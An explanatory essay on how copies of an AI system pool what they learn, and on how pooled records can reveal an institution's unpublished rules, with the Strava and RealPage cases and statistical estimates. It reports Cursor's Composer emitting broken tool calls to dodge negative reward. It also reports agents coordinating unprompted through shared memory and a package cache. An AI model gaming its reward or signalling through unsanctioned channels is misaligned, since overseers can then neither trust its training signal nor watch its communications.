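# Shared memory and fleet learning: what an AI system can infer about institutions from many instances

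## How copies of one AI system come to share what they learn

Fleet learning is the practice of improving every running copy of an AI system using what all the copies experience. For example, suppose a thousand medical practices each run a copy of the same AI system to file claims with the same insurer. Each copy receives only the results of its own claims, such as an approval, a refusal with a short code, or a payment after nine days or after forty. When the insurer refuses a claim for a knee scan, the copy that filed it cannot tell whether the insurer has a rule against such claims, a clerk made a mistake or the practice forgot a form. Anyone who compared the results from all thousand copies could often tell which it was. They might also notice that claims above a certain sum always wait for a second reviewer, even if the insurer has never published that limit. The gain grows with the number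 of copies, and ordinary statistics can measure it.

Businesses roughly like this already exist. athenahealth, an American company that runs billing software for medical practices, says in its sales page *Comparing AI-native, AI add-on, and traditional RCM* that its network handles over 315 million claims a year and includes more than 160,000 providers.

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI system, with its own inputs and working context (the text available to the model during a task). The *fleet* is all the instances of one system that run at the same time. *Task feedback* is what an instance observes about the result of its work, such as an approval, an error or a delay. *Pooled experience* is task records or lessons from several instances that someone has combined so that they can influence other instances. This pool may yield *institutional knowledge*, which is knowledge of how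 an organisation works in practice, including its limits, schedules, checks, exceptions and dealings with others. The medical practices in the example are *contributing institutions*, because their own records enter the pool. The insurer is an *observed institution*. It appears in every practice's records, contributes none of its own and has no contract with the company that runs the fleet.

The claims system is also a *domain-restricted system*, meaning that its designers limit it to the knowledge and actions that one field of work needs. To file a claim, it needs to know the billing codes, the forms and the published terms of the policy, but not how large a claim can be before a human reviews it or in which weeks the reviewers fall behind. A designer might want to keep such knowledge out because a system, or a person misusing it, would need it to get around an institution's checks. If the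 system turns out to pursue something its designers did not intend, it can do less damage if it lacks this knowledge. A more everyday worry is that a system that acts on patterns nobody wrote down is harder to predict from its specification and harder for its owners to explain to a regulator.

### Cars, robots and identical copies

Tesla used the phrase "fleet learning" for its cars, and robotics laboratories took a similar approach in the 2010s, with several identical arms feeding data to one grasping model. Section 16 of Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, gives the clearest early account of why this is useful. Tesla was then building about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware, and their driving experience went to a central development process, which sent improved software back to all of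 them. Drexler observed that discussions of advanced AI since Turing had instead assumed agents that learn as individuals, as people do.

If the N agents in a fleet learn separately, costs and benefits both grow with N, and the time each agent needs to learn a task stays the same. If they pool their experience, the time needed to gather a given amount of it falls to 1/N of what a single agent would need, and each agent's share of the training cost falls to 1/N as well. Supervision also takes less human effort, since a human who has to advise on every new situation advises once for the whole fleet. Drexler added that if developers promptly correct the cause of a new error, the chance that any particular agent encounters that error is at most 1/N. Central learning also lets developers test an upgrade before they release it.

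Applied to the insurer, this means that a thousand instances collect as many records in one day as a single instance would in a thousand days. But records from one Tuesday don't show how the insurer behaves in December. Drexler assumed that the agents work in similar environments, and a thousand instances dealing with one insurer meet that condition better than cars on different roads. He was writing about skill at tasks such as driving, but the same arithmetic applies to learning another organisation's habits. He also saw no conflict between pooling experience and building narrow systems. His report favours task-focused systems over a single general agent, and section 16 presents aggregated experience as the natural way to develop agents for a shared task.

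In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, described a more direct form of sharing. Because a digital model can run identically on many machines, thousands of copies can each study a different dataset and then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Averaging works because the copies are identical, so a given weight plays the same part in each of them. Knowledge that depends on the quirks of one piece of hardware cannot be shared this way. A younger machine has to learn it by imitating an older machine's outputs, a process Hinton called slow and painful.

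His point concerns training, however. Most deployed language models run with fixed weights, so when an instance discovers something about an insurer, there is no weight change to average. Other instances can learn of the discovery only if a later training run includes the logs or if it is shared some other way, outside the weights.

### Writing and reading a shared state

The routes outside the weights have a common form. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, set it out for an agent that serves many users and keeps a persistent state S between them. After each interaction the agent performs a write:

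S' = W(S, u, x, y, a)

Here u is the user, x the user's input, y the agent's output and a any action it took, such as a database query. When a later user u′ arrives with input x′, the agent performs a read and then answers:

z = R(S', u′, x′)

(y′, a′) = f(u′, x′, z)

The function f is the model, and z is the part of the shared state that it sees. In the insurer example, x is a clinic's request to file a claim, a is the filing, and the write adds a line to S. The refusal usually comes days later, so an instance records it in a second write when it checks the claim's status. When a different clinic then asks for help with a similar claim, R retrieves the line, and the new instance attaches a form that nobody at its clinic mentioned.

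Yang and colleagues illustrate the transfer with a hospital database. One user asks how many patients there were last year and specifies that "last year" means the past twelve months. The agent stores the exchange, although the user did not intend to share it. Another user, who never learns of the first, later asks the same question without the definition and gets the count for the past twelve months, which is wrong if they meant the calendar year.

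What the instances share depends on whether R uses u′. If R returns only what the same user wrote earlier, the instances share a storage system and nothing else. If R doesn't filter by user, everything one customer's instance writes is available to other customers' instances. Yang and colleagues examined two mechanisms of this second kind. With a shared memory bank, R looks up stored records that resemble the current task. With a shared context, the conversation history itself remains in the context across users.

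### Retraining on pooled logs

Retraining replaces f and leaves S unchanged. The operator collects records of what instances did and how people responded, turns the responses into a training signal, and adjusts the weights.

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has described this process in unusual detail. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept with a keypress or ignore. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reported that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. They explained its training with a simplified reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore does best to show a suggestion when its chance of acceptance is above one in four,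 and nothing when it is lower. The method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor repeatedly released a new version, collected responses and trained again, in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours. Cursor later extended the approach to its coding agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described distilling billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) into reward signals and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

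This channel stores lessons as changes to the model's weights. Nobody can read the weights to find out which customer taught the model what, and an operator cannot hide a lesson from some users while it serves them all the same model. Sharing can take anywhere from hours, at Cursor, to months, at companies that retrain only for a named release. Limits on sharing apply before training, through rules about whose records the operator may use. GitHub, the code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train models on interaction data from individual users of its Copilot assistant unless they opted out. The data include which suggestions a user accepted or changed, file names and repository structure. GitHub excluded customers on its business and enterprise plans.

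Composer's training also produced a small example of a model adapting to an organisation's unwritten rule. Cursor's pipeline discarded records in which the model had made an invalid tool call, a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer then began to emit broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. No user had told the model about the discarded records. It adapted to a pattern that existed only in the rewards, across many interactions. An insurer's refusals would give a much weaker signal, because Cursor's pipeline scored the model directly. A model can also adapt to a rule without being able to state it. Still, the episode is a reason to doubt that pooled feedback teaches only the skill its designers had in mind.

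### A memory that several instances write to

A shared memory is a store outside the model's weights that several instances write to and read from. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* documents one for Managed Agents, a service on which developers run agents built on the Claude models. By default, each session starts with a fresh context, and whatever the agent worked out is lost when the session ends. A developer can attach a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears to the agent as an ordinary folder. The agent reads and edits these documents with its usual file tools, and its changes sync across all sessions that share the store, so one instance can use what another has learned while both are still running.

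The developer decides which memory stores each session can use. A session can have up to eight, each with read-only or read-and-write access. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives the example of an organisation-wide store that agents can only read, combined with stores for individual users that agents can read and write to. The stores belong to a workspace, the developer's own area on the platform. A billing company that serves a thousand clinics from one workspace could give each clinic a separate store, which Anthropic lists as a common arrangement, or it could attach a single writable store to every session. The software supports both, so keeping the clinics' information separate depends on how the billing company configures the stores.

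GitHub restricts sharing more tightly in Copilot. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, January 2026) describes a memory shared by Copilot's coding, code-review and command-line agents. An agent that notices a useful fact, such as that a version number must match in three different files, stores it together with the lines of code that support it. When another agent starts work on the same repository (a project's collection of code), the system adds the most recent memories to its prompt, and the agent checks the cited lines before relying on them. Agents can create memories only from the activity of contributors with write permission, only users with read permission can start tasks that use them, and the memories never leave the repository. They expire after 28 days, according to GitHub's announcement of the preview, but an agent that confirms a fact can store it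 again for another 28 days. The feature has been on by default for GitHub's individual paid plans since March 2026.

A memory of this kind can still hold institutional knowledge about how one software team works, but it cannot combine what a thousand teams have each seen of the same outside supplier.

### Instructions distilled from past tasks

Raw memories accumulate, contradict one another and become outdated, so many developers have a model read a batch of past work and condense it into rules, notes or skills (short written procedures that an instance loads when a task needs them). Every instance then starts with the result.

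In May 2026 Anthropic introduced such a step for Managed Agents under the name "dreaming". Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a job that takes an existing memory store and between 1 and 100 transcripts of past sessions, and writes a reorganised store with duplicates merged, outdated entries replaced and new insights added. The job runs for minutes to a few hours, and developers can instruct it to, say, concentrate on coding style and ignore one-off repairs. By default it writes to a new store, which a person can inspect or discard, but Anthropic also documents a setting that lets it write directly to the existing one. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasted dreaming with the older technique of compaction, in which a chatbot condenses one long conversation with one agent. Dreaming works across agents, and Anthropic advertises this in *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), promising "patterns that a single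 agent can't see on its own", including recurring mistakes and workflows on which agents converge.

Distillation changes what information leaves the original customer. A stored record might show that an insurer returned one clinic's claim for one patient on 3 March. The distilled rule is that this insurer wants a referral letter with every scan. Because the rule leaves out the clinic, the patient and the date, an operator may feel free to share it with every customer, and that may well be fine for the customers' privacy. Leaving out those details makes no difference to the insurer, because the rule still describes its conduct.

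Billing companies have profited from knowing such rules for years. In a June 2026 press release, athenahealth said its staff identify more than 5,800 insurer rules a year. It also said it was extending an AI system that monitors every rejection and denial and updates a library of claim-processing rules the same day. If these statements are accurate, a claim denied at one practice in the morning could change how claims from practices across the network go out that evening.

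### Traces left in the outside world

Instances can also affect one another without a common memory, when one changes something that another later comes across. Biologists call this *stigmergy*, a word first applied to termites, whose half-built columns prompt other termites to keep building. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) sets out the four components that the theorist Francis Heylighen distinguished: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a rule that links the trace to later actions. In the notation above, S is now a piece of the world, which an instance writes to through its action a and reads through ordinary observation.

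For language-model agents, the medium is often an everyday one, such as the shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues listed in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Developers use the effect deliberately. *Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes scheduled agents that coordinate through a project's issue board, where some report problems and others propose repairs for them. In the claims example, the medium could be the insurer's web portal, if a note that one clinic's instance attaches to a patient's file is visible to the instance at another clinic treating the same patient.

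A trace can be read by anyone who can see the place where it was left, which may include people and systems outside the fleet, and it takes effect as soon as somebody looks. The operator may not know that the channel exists. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) reports that agents with a common writable store can coordinate through it even when nobody has told them to collaborate or that the store is shared. The paper also cites an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into an incident in July 2026, in which roughly 1,200 agents communicated through a package cache. Software uses such a cache to keep downloaded components, and nobody had designed this one for messages.

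### What the operator can see and what the system can use

An operator that keeps logs of every instance can learn a great deal about the insurer without the AI system learning anything. Older practice at athenahealth came close to this. KMWorld's *Data drives decision making in healthcare* describes how a team watched patterns of denials across all clients, an analyst looked for the root cause, and the company then added a rule to the software to prevent the denial. The analysts understood the insurer, but the software received only one finished rule at a time, with no access to the evidence behind it or to anything else the team had noticed.

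In the model, logs affect what an instance can do only if they reach it through z or have already shaped f. A dashboard that people consult doesn't make either happen, but a dreaming job does. The job also does more than pass on finished rules, because a model reads up to a hundred transcripts together and writes the conclusions itself. Whether the system has a pooled view of an institution therefore depends on which processes read the logs and where their output goes, and the amount of data in the operator's archive is a poor guide to whether it has one.

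Conversely, a system may use something that its operator has not noticed. Cursor's staff discovered the broken tool calls only after training had produced them. Anthropic quotes a customer whose document-checking service uses shared memory as saying that its agents had identified and remembered common issues, "including ones we didn't think about". Lessons stored as text are easier to trace than those in retrained weights, which offer no comparable record. Anthropic keeps a version of every change to the text for at least 30 days and attributes each write to a session, so a developer can find out where a lesson came from.

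Archived records that only analysts read this year can become training data or input to a distillation job next year, after a change in settings or policy. An operator who wants to keep a claims system from learning about insurers has to control those later uses as well as the memory that its instances share today.

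## How harmless items add up to a picture of an institution

An insurer would care little if a neighbouring clinic learned of one refused claim, but it might well object if someone studied a hundred thousand of them together. *Aggregation* means combining items that reveal little on their own into a set that reveals more. Designers of secure databases have studied it since at least the 1980s, and American secrecy law has a version of it.

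### Aggregation and inference

Database researchers distinguish aggregation problems from inference problems. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1990s guide by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, describes both in databases that hold information at several levels of secrecy. Under its definition of aggregation, taken from Teresa Lunt's 1989 paper "Aggregation and Inference: Facts and Fallacies", a problem exists when the owner of the data explicitly treats a collection as more secret than any item in it. An inference problem exists when authorised users can use facts they are allowed to see to deduce something they have no authority to know.

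Aggregation and inference can occur separately. If an insurer gives a plain reason with every refusal, and each clinic has come across three or four of its rules, the refusals from all the clinics together contain most of the insurer's rule book. This is aggregation without inference, because nobody has to deduce anything. Inference without aggregation occurs when one clinic receives a single letter from the insurer's "second-level review team" and deduces that there is also a first level. A fleet can do both by pooling records for a model to read. The model may conclude that claims above $5,000 go to a second reviewer, although no record mentions a limit.

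Ashby and colleagues noted that neither problem requires anyone to get past a security mechanism. The leak comes from what the data mean. In the claims example, every instance may have been authorized to see everything it saw.

They also separated two forms of aggregation. In *data association*, the link between items of different kinds is sensitive. A list of employees and a list of salaries may each be open to everyone, while the link between a name and a salary is confidential. In *cardinal aggregation*, the items are all of one kind and the sensitivity comes from having many of them. A database designer can control data association by giving the link its own, higher classification. Ashby and colleagues reported that effective controls for cardinal aggregation were still a research problem. One difficulty is that there is no particular record to hide. If ten thousand claims reveal an insurer's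 review limit, a different ten thousand would probably reveal it too.

Inferences also differ in strength. Ashby and colleagues described three grades, which researchers at the institute SRI had proposed. In a deductive channel, the hidden fact follows from the visible ones by strict logic. In an abductive channel, it follows only if the reader adds an assumption. In a probabilistic channel, the visible facts make the hidden one more likely than its owner is willing to accept. A fleet's inferences about an insurer from delays and refusals are nearly always probabilistic, so they depend on the number of records.

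Many researchers simplified the problem by assuming that users know only what the database contains. Ashby and colleagues warned that a real adversary would also use common sense, common knowledge and specialist knowledge of the field. A language model's training supplies plenty of this outside information, including material on billing codes, insurance and office routines. If that training included the fact that insurers often set a threshold for manual review, the model only has to find this insurer's threshold.

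### The compilation rule and the mosaic theory

Section 1.7(e) of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified national security information, lets US officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items. The compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the order's standards for classification and that the individual items don't already reveal. NASA's regulations repeat this rule in *§ 1203.302*, which LegalFix reproduces.

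A large collection does not qualify through its size alone, because the association has to be an additional one. A thousand published contracts stay unclassified unless together they reveal something that no single contract does, such as which companies supply a secret programme. In the claims example, the additional relationship is between the size of a claim and the delay before payment. An insurer cannot use the rule, which covers only national security, but the same test can be applied to any pool of records by asking what the whole set reveals that no single item does.

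Intelligence agencies call this idea the *mosaic theory*. As the legal scholar David Pozen defined it in 2005, scattered items of little or no use to the person who holds them can become significant when that person combines them with others (reprinted in FreeGovInfo's *New paper on “The Mosaic Theory”*). The US Supreme Court had made the same point in *CIA v. Sims*, observing that what seems trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to "one who has a broad view of the scene" (quoted in emptywheel's *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*).

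The government often uses the mosaic theory to justify keeping documents secret. Anyone may ask a federal agency for its records under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency can answer that even a dull document might be the missing piece in a foreign analyst's mosaic. Pozen, in the Yale Law Journal, traced how agencies pressed this argument harder after the attacks of September 2001. He accepted that the theory is essentially valid but criticised the way agencies applied it as unfalsifiable and open to abuse. A judge who has not seen the other pieces cannot show that a document is *not* the missing one, so the argument can justify withholding almost anything. Pozen wanted judges to examine such claims more strictly. In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) likewise found the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but observed that people usually offer it as an argument.

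Someone who wanted to restrict fleets could overreach in the same way. Any claim record might contribute to somebody's picture of an insurer, so a ban on sharing whatever might contribute would end all sharing. Motro, Marks and Jajodia (1994) observed in *Aggregation in Relational Databases* that releasing a small part of a database is often safe when releasing a large part is not. As a more disciplined approach, they suggested letting the owner name the specific secrets that need protection from too much disclosure. An insurer might name the amount that triggers a second review, and people could then check whether a particular pool would reveal it.

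### What a pool must contain

To describe an institution from a pool of records, a reader needs a label or clue that links records to the same organisation, comparable outcomes, and enough variety in the cases. In the invented example below, four clinics send claims for the same procedure to the same insurer.

| Clinic | Size of claim | Days until payment |
|---|---|---|
| A | $900 | 9 |
| B | $4,700 | 10 |
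| C | $5,200 | 31 |
| D | $11,000 | 33 |

Each clinic knows only its own row, and clinic C may explain its delay by supposing that a clerk was on holiday. Anyone who sees all four rows will suspect that claims above some limit between $4,700 and $5,200 wait for an extra check. Four rows are too few to be sure, but the guess is specific enough to test against further claims.

If nothing in the pool showed which insurer received each claim, the rows might come from four insurers that work at different speeds. But a pool stripped of insurers' names may still describe a particular insurer, because insurers use different forms, refusal codes and web portals, and a reader can often sort anonymous records by these clues.

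The clinics must also record outcomes the same way. If clinic A counts the days from the patient's visit and clinic C counts them from the insurer's receipt of the claim, a difference in their results may come from the clinics' habits. The same problem arises if one clinic enters "denied" where another enters "needs correction". A fleet has an advantage over people who compare notes, because every instance can record its results in the same format.

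Variety matters because a pool holds no information about situations that never arose. If every clinic files claims of about $900, you can't learn from a million rows how the insurer handles a $5,000 claim. Cases must also vary in more than one way. If all the large claims are for surgery, nobody can tell whether the insurer is slow with large claims or with surgery. One clinic tends to file similar claims all year, but a thousand clinics of different kinds will fill many of these gaps without planning to.

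How an institution's data entered the pool also matters. A landlord who licenses pricing software and sends it lease data is a contributing institution, and can negotiate the terms or leave. An army whose soldiers upload their morning runs to a fitness service is an observed institution. It has no contract to cancel and may not know the pool exists.

### Strava's map of exercise routes

Strava is a service on which people record runs and bicycle rides with a phone or fitness tracker. In November 2017 it published a world map showing where its users had exercised. The map included roughly one billion activities from 2015 to 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Fitness Tracking & Privacy*. Sly's 2018 Washington Post report, *U.S. Soldiers are Revealing Sensitive and Dangerous Information*, gave the number of Strava users as 27 million. Silicon Republic's *Strava global heatmap might be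 too hot to handle for the military* noted that Strava left out activities users had marked as private.

Each record was the GPS route of one outing. A two-kilometre loop in a desert shows that somebody ran there and very little else. In January 2018 Nathan Ruser, an Australian student who analysed conflicts, noticed what many such loops showed when combined on a heat map. Iraq and Syria were almost entirely dark, with a few scattered points of light. The Post, quoted in BGR's *Viral Fitness Tracker Heat Map Could Reveal Key Military Secrets*, reported that zooming in on these points showed the outlines of known American bases, along with other sites that might be sensitive. Fox News reported that the map also showed the Hmeimim airbase in Syria, which Russian forces used.

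Nobody at Strava had labelled a base, but the coordinates tied the runs to one place. As Fortune (2018) explained, so many people in North America and Europe record their exercise that it is hard to pick out any one group by eye. In a war zone, hardly anyone except soldiers and aid workers wears an expensive tracker, so the dark areas around the bases on Strava's map were as informative as the lit routes. The routes were easy to compare because all of them were GPS tracks, and they varied because different people ran in different parts of a base.

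Anyone with a web browser could read the map. Strava responded that the map showed aggregated data and that users could choose not to share theirs. This addressed the runners' privacy, since merging many runs makes it harder to tell who ran, but merging also makes the place where they ran brighter on the map. Because each soldier chose whether to share, the armed forces could protect their secret only by giving orders to their own people. *The Strava Heat Map and the End of Secrets* (Hsu, 2018) reported that the US military began to re-examine its security policies.

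Bellingcat's *How to Use and Interpret Data from Strava's Activity Map* (2018) contains two reasons not to overstate what the map shows about aggregation. The map included routes that only one person had taken, so it could reveal a single soldier's patrol without any aggregation. Satellite images also already showed most of the sites, so the map mainly added evidence of where people were active. In addition, a human did the reasoning, since Ruser recognised the bases from the points that Strava's software plotted.

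### RealPage and the leases of competing landlords

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large property managers as defendants in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025) reprints the amended complaint, which makes detailed allegations about the data and the software. RealPage settled with the department without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing.

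One record was a lease that listed the apartment, its floor plan, the advertised rent, the rent after discounts and the lease term. A competitor could find the advertised rent on a website, but not the discount, and landlords do not publish renewal rents. A competitor who saw a single lease would learn what one tenant pays.

Two RealPage programs, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management (AIRM), priced about three million apartments, and the landlords who used them shared data that RealPage updated every night. RealPage also collected data from customers of its other products, such as its property management software. According to the department, this gave it access to confidential information from over 16 million apartments. Its staff also made more than 50,000 phone calls a month to ask landlords about rents, discounts and vacancies.

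According to the department, AIRM used this pool at three stages. During training, a machine-learning model processed millions of leases and applications to estimate how supply and demand behave, and RealPage applied the resulting parameters to every AIRM customer. To recommend a price for a floor plan, the program selected nearby properties with similar floor plans and rents, calculated the lowest and highest rents among them, and estimated how many leases the landlord would win or lose at each price. To price an individual apartment, it could also consider when competitors' leases would expire. In the notation for shared state, training changed the model, f, and the later stages added competitors' records to z, the information the program used for the task at hand.

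RealPage held the leases and showed a landlord a recommended rent and a chart that placed the landlord's own floor plan between the market's lowest and highest rents, after some smoothing. The chart showed the landlord the range of rents that competitors actually got, without the landlord opening any competitor's lease. Renters had no comparable view. RealPage told one landlord that, with competitors' data, "we may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase for that day".

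The landlords knew that they were contributing institutions. A revenue manager at Greystar, one of the largest, testified that she understood that her company's data was pooled with its competitors' data. The records met the conditions for a detailed picture unusually well because they identified the property and floor plan, gave the rents that tenants had agreed to pay, and covered both new leases and renewals over two to three years.

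Strava's map and RealPage's software show that pooled records can contain a picture of an institution, but neither is evidence that an AI system would find that picture without being asked. Although RealPage's AIRM used machine learning, people decided what it should estimate, gathered the data for that purpose and designed the chart that landlords read.

RealPage and the Department of Justice announced their settlement in November 2025, and a federal judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The settlement did not require RealPage to pay damages, Newsday reported. It sets different limits for running the software and for training it, according to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). When the software recommends a rent, it may not use nonpublic data from competing properties, with narrow exceptions for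 some old survey data and for buildings with a short history, whose owners may use records from a different metropolitan area. For training, RealPage may use only data that are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force. Its three existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and any new model trained on nonpublic data may not distinguish between places within the country at all.

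These limits weaken two of the conditions for building a picture of an institution. Without local variables, a model has no label that ties a pattern to one city's landlords, and it cannot learn from year-old leases what those landlords charge today. It can still learn how renters in general respond to a renewal offer. An outside monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment lasts for seven unless the department ends it early. Common Dreams published remarks by Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who called the settlement a sham because landlords can also fix prices with public data.

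The department went further in July 2026 in a proposed settlement with Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments. Under its terms, Willow Bridge's own pricing software may not pool pricing data from buildings with different owners, even when all of those owners are its clients, according to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026). Private lawsuits and state cases ran alongside the federal one. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a court in Tennessee approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters. Several states are still pursuing their own claims against RealPage and have argued that the federal settlement does not resolve them, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

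The department based the RealPage terms partly on the principle that firms should not use their competitors' nonpublic data to set prices. That principle protects renters when competing landlords contribute to one pool. It seems to give much less protection to an observed institution such as an insurer, because clinics can pool what they know about the insurer's review limit without learning anything about one another's prices, and the insurer is not their competitor.

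## How much more a thousand instances can infer than one

We can calculate how much pooling adds to what clinics know about the insurer's limit. Suppose the insurer automatically approves every claim of up to $5,000, refuses every larger one until a person has reviewed it, and does not publish this rule. One instance files 12 claims a year with this insurer, and a fleet of 1,000 files 12,000. Claim sizes depend on the patients' treatment and are spread randomly and evenly between $0 and $10,000. Real claims probably bunch towards the low end, but an even spread simplifies the arithmetic. The results describe how much information the records contain, but a language model might not extract it.

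### Locating a hidden limit

At the end of the year, an instance can look up its largest approved claim and its smallest refused claim. The limit lies between them, so the gap measures the remaining uncertainty about the limit.

Let L be the width of the range, $10,000, and n the number of claims. Any one claim misses the stretch of width x just above the limit with probability 1 − x/L, and all n claims miss it with probability (1 − x/L)ⁿ. Integrating that probability over x, from 0 to L, gives the average distance from the limit up to the smallest refused claim:

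∫ (1 − x/L)ⁿ dx = L/(n + 1)

The average distance down to the largest approved claim is the same, so:

expected gap ≈ 2L/(n + 1)

The average width of the gap is about 20,000/13, or $1,538, for one instance and 20,000/12,001, or $1.67, for the fleet. The formula is approximate because no claim can fall beyond the ends of the range, but with the limit in the middle, the correction to the first figure is only 19 cents. Guessing the midpoint of the gap gives an average error of a quarter of its width, or $385 for one instance and 42 cents for the fleet.

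The factor of 2 arises because the gaps between random draws vary in width, and a fixed point is more likely to fall in a wide gap than in a narrow one. Kreider (2026), in *A Spacing Estimator*, gives the average gap between neighbouring draws as L/(n + 1), which is $769 for 12 claims and half the figure above. By Kreider's variance formula, the standard deviation of the gaps is $712, nearly as large as the average. Bogomolny, in *Expectation of Interval Length on Circle*, derives the factor by placing the points on a circle. The n random points and the fixed one cut the circle into n + 1 arcs of equal average length, and the interval around the fixed point consists of the two arcs that meet there.

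An insurer would probably choose a round number, and a reader who assumes this needs far fewer claims. If the limit must be a multiple of $500, one approved claim between $4,500 and $5,000 and one refused claim between $5,000 and $5,500 are enough to identify it. Forty random claims include both about three-quarters of the time. Four clinics together file that many in ten months, while a single clinic takes a little over three years. A fleet of a thousand is much larger than needed to infer a fact this simple.

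The calculation also assumes that the insurer always follows its rule. If its staff wrongly approve one in a hundred of the claims above the limit, the fleet's records will contain about 60 such approvals, and the largest approved claim will be close to $10,000. A better estimate of the limit is then the amount that leaves the fewest exceptions. With 12,000 claims, this estimate still comes within a few dollars of the limit, because moving the candidate limit by $10 in either direction adds about a dozen exceptions. A single clinic with one wrong approval among its 12 claims would be unlikely to recognise it as a mistake.

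### Rates and rare events

Many facts about an institution are frequencies. Suppose the insurer asks for an extra document on one claim in ten, regardless of size. Count each request as 1 and each claim without a request as 0. A single outcome then has variance p(1 − p), where p is the true rate, and the average of n independent outcomes has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed share and the true one, is the square root of this:

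√(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 0.1, the standard error is 8.7 percentage points for one instance and 0.27 for the fleet. About 28% of clinics would receive no requests all year and might conclude that the insurer never makes them. If the insurer raised its rate to 12% the following year, each clinic would receive on average only a quarter of a request more, but the difference in the fleet's records would be about five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance.

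A thousand times as many records made the gap around the limit more than 900 times narrower, but they reduce the error in a rate only by a factor of √1,000, or about 32. Two claims are enough to locate the limit closely if one falls just below it and the other just above. No single claim can improve the estimate of a rate that much, because each outcome moves the average only slightly.

For a rare event, the first thing to learn is that it happens at all. Suppose the insurer picks one claim in a thousand for a full audit of the patient's file. The chance of at least one audit in n claims is:

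1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the chance per claim, in this case 0.001. For one instance the result is 1.2%, and for the fleet it is over 99.99%. A 95% chance of seeing an audit takes about 3/q claims, or 3,000. A clinic would need 250 years to file that many, and the fleet needs three months.

Clinics across the fleet can expect a total of 12 audits a year, whether or not anyone pools the records. Without pooling, about a dozen clinics each have one puzzling audit and nothing to compare it with. The pooled records would show fairly well what an audit involves, including which documents the auditors request and how long payment is delayed. They would be weaker evidence of what triggers an audit, since a dozen cases will share some features by chance.

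### What a larger pool cannot fix

The formulas above treat claims as independent, but claims from the same clinic resemble one another. Take the average time the insurer needs to pay. Each clinic has its own average, which depends on its patients and its paperwork, and these averages vary between clinics with variance τ². Individual claims vary around their clinic's average with variance σ². If k customers each contribute m tasks, the variance of the pooled mean is:

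τ²/k + σ²/(km)

The first term comes from averaging over k clinics and the second from averaging over all km claims. A longer history with the same clinics increases m, which reduces only the second term, while adding clinics reduces both. The table below assumes a standard deviation of 4 days across clinics' averages and 10 days across claims within a clinic.

| Clinics (k) | Claims from each (m) | Total claims | Standard error of the mean |
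|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 4.9 days |
| 1 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 4.0 days |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 | 0.41 days |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 0.16 days |

A single clinic with 12,000 claims knows its average payment time almost exactly, but it can't tell how much of that time comes from the insurer's usual practice and how much from the clinic's own paperwork. Even after decades of serving one customer, an instance therefore can't answer this question as well as a fleet can, although it may have all the information its customer needs.

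Some errors survive any amount of averaging. Suppose every instance starts the clock when it finishes a claim, but the software holds claims overnight before it sends them. Each record is then a day too long, and so is the average of 12,000 records. If all records share a bias b, the mean squared error of the pooled mean is:

b² + τ²/k + σ²/(km)

In the bottom row of the table, the last two terms add up to 0.024, while a bias of one day adds 1. Copies of one system are especially prone to such a bias. A thousand billing clerks would misread an ambiguous refusal code in different ways, and some of their mistakes would cancel out, but identical models are likely to misread it the same way at every clinic. A uniform format makes a fleet's records easy to compare, but it doesn't correct a mistake they all contain.

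Old records can also mislead. If the insurer lowers its limit from $5,000 to $4,000 halfway through the year, the fleet's records will include about 600 approved claims between those amounts and about 600 refused ones. Without dates, the insurer would seem to approve about half of these claims at random. Dates make the change visible within a day or so, because the fleet files three or four claims of this size every day, while a single clinic files about one a year. In the month after the change, the fleet files 1,000 new claims, enough to narrow the new limit to an expected gap of $20. A clinic on its own needs a year to narrow the expected gap to $1,538, and by then the insurer may have moved the limit again. Pooling is therefore particularly useful for rules that change often, as long as the records carry dates and the reader gives less weight to old ones.

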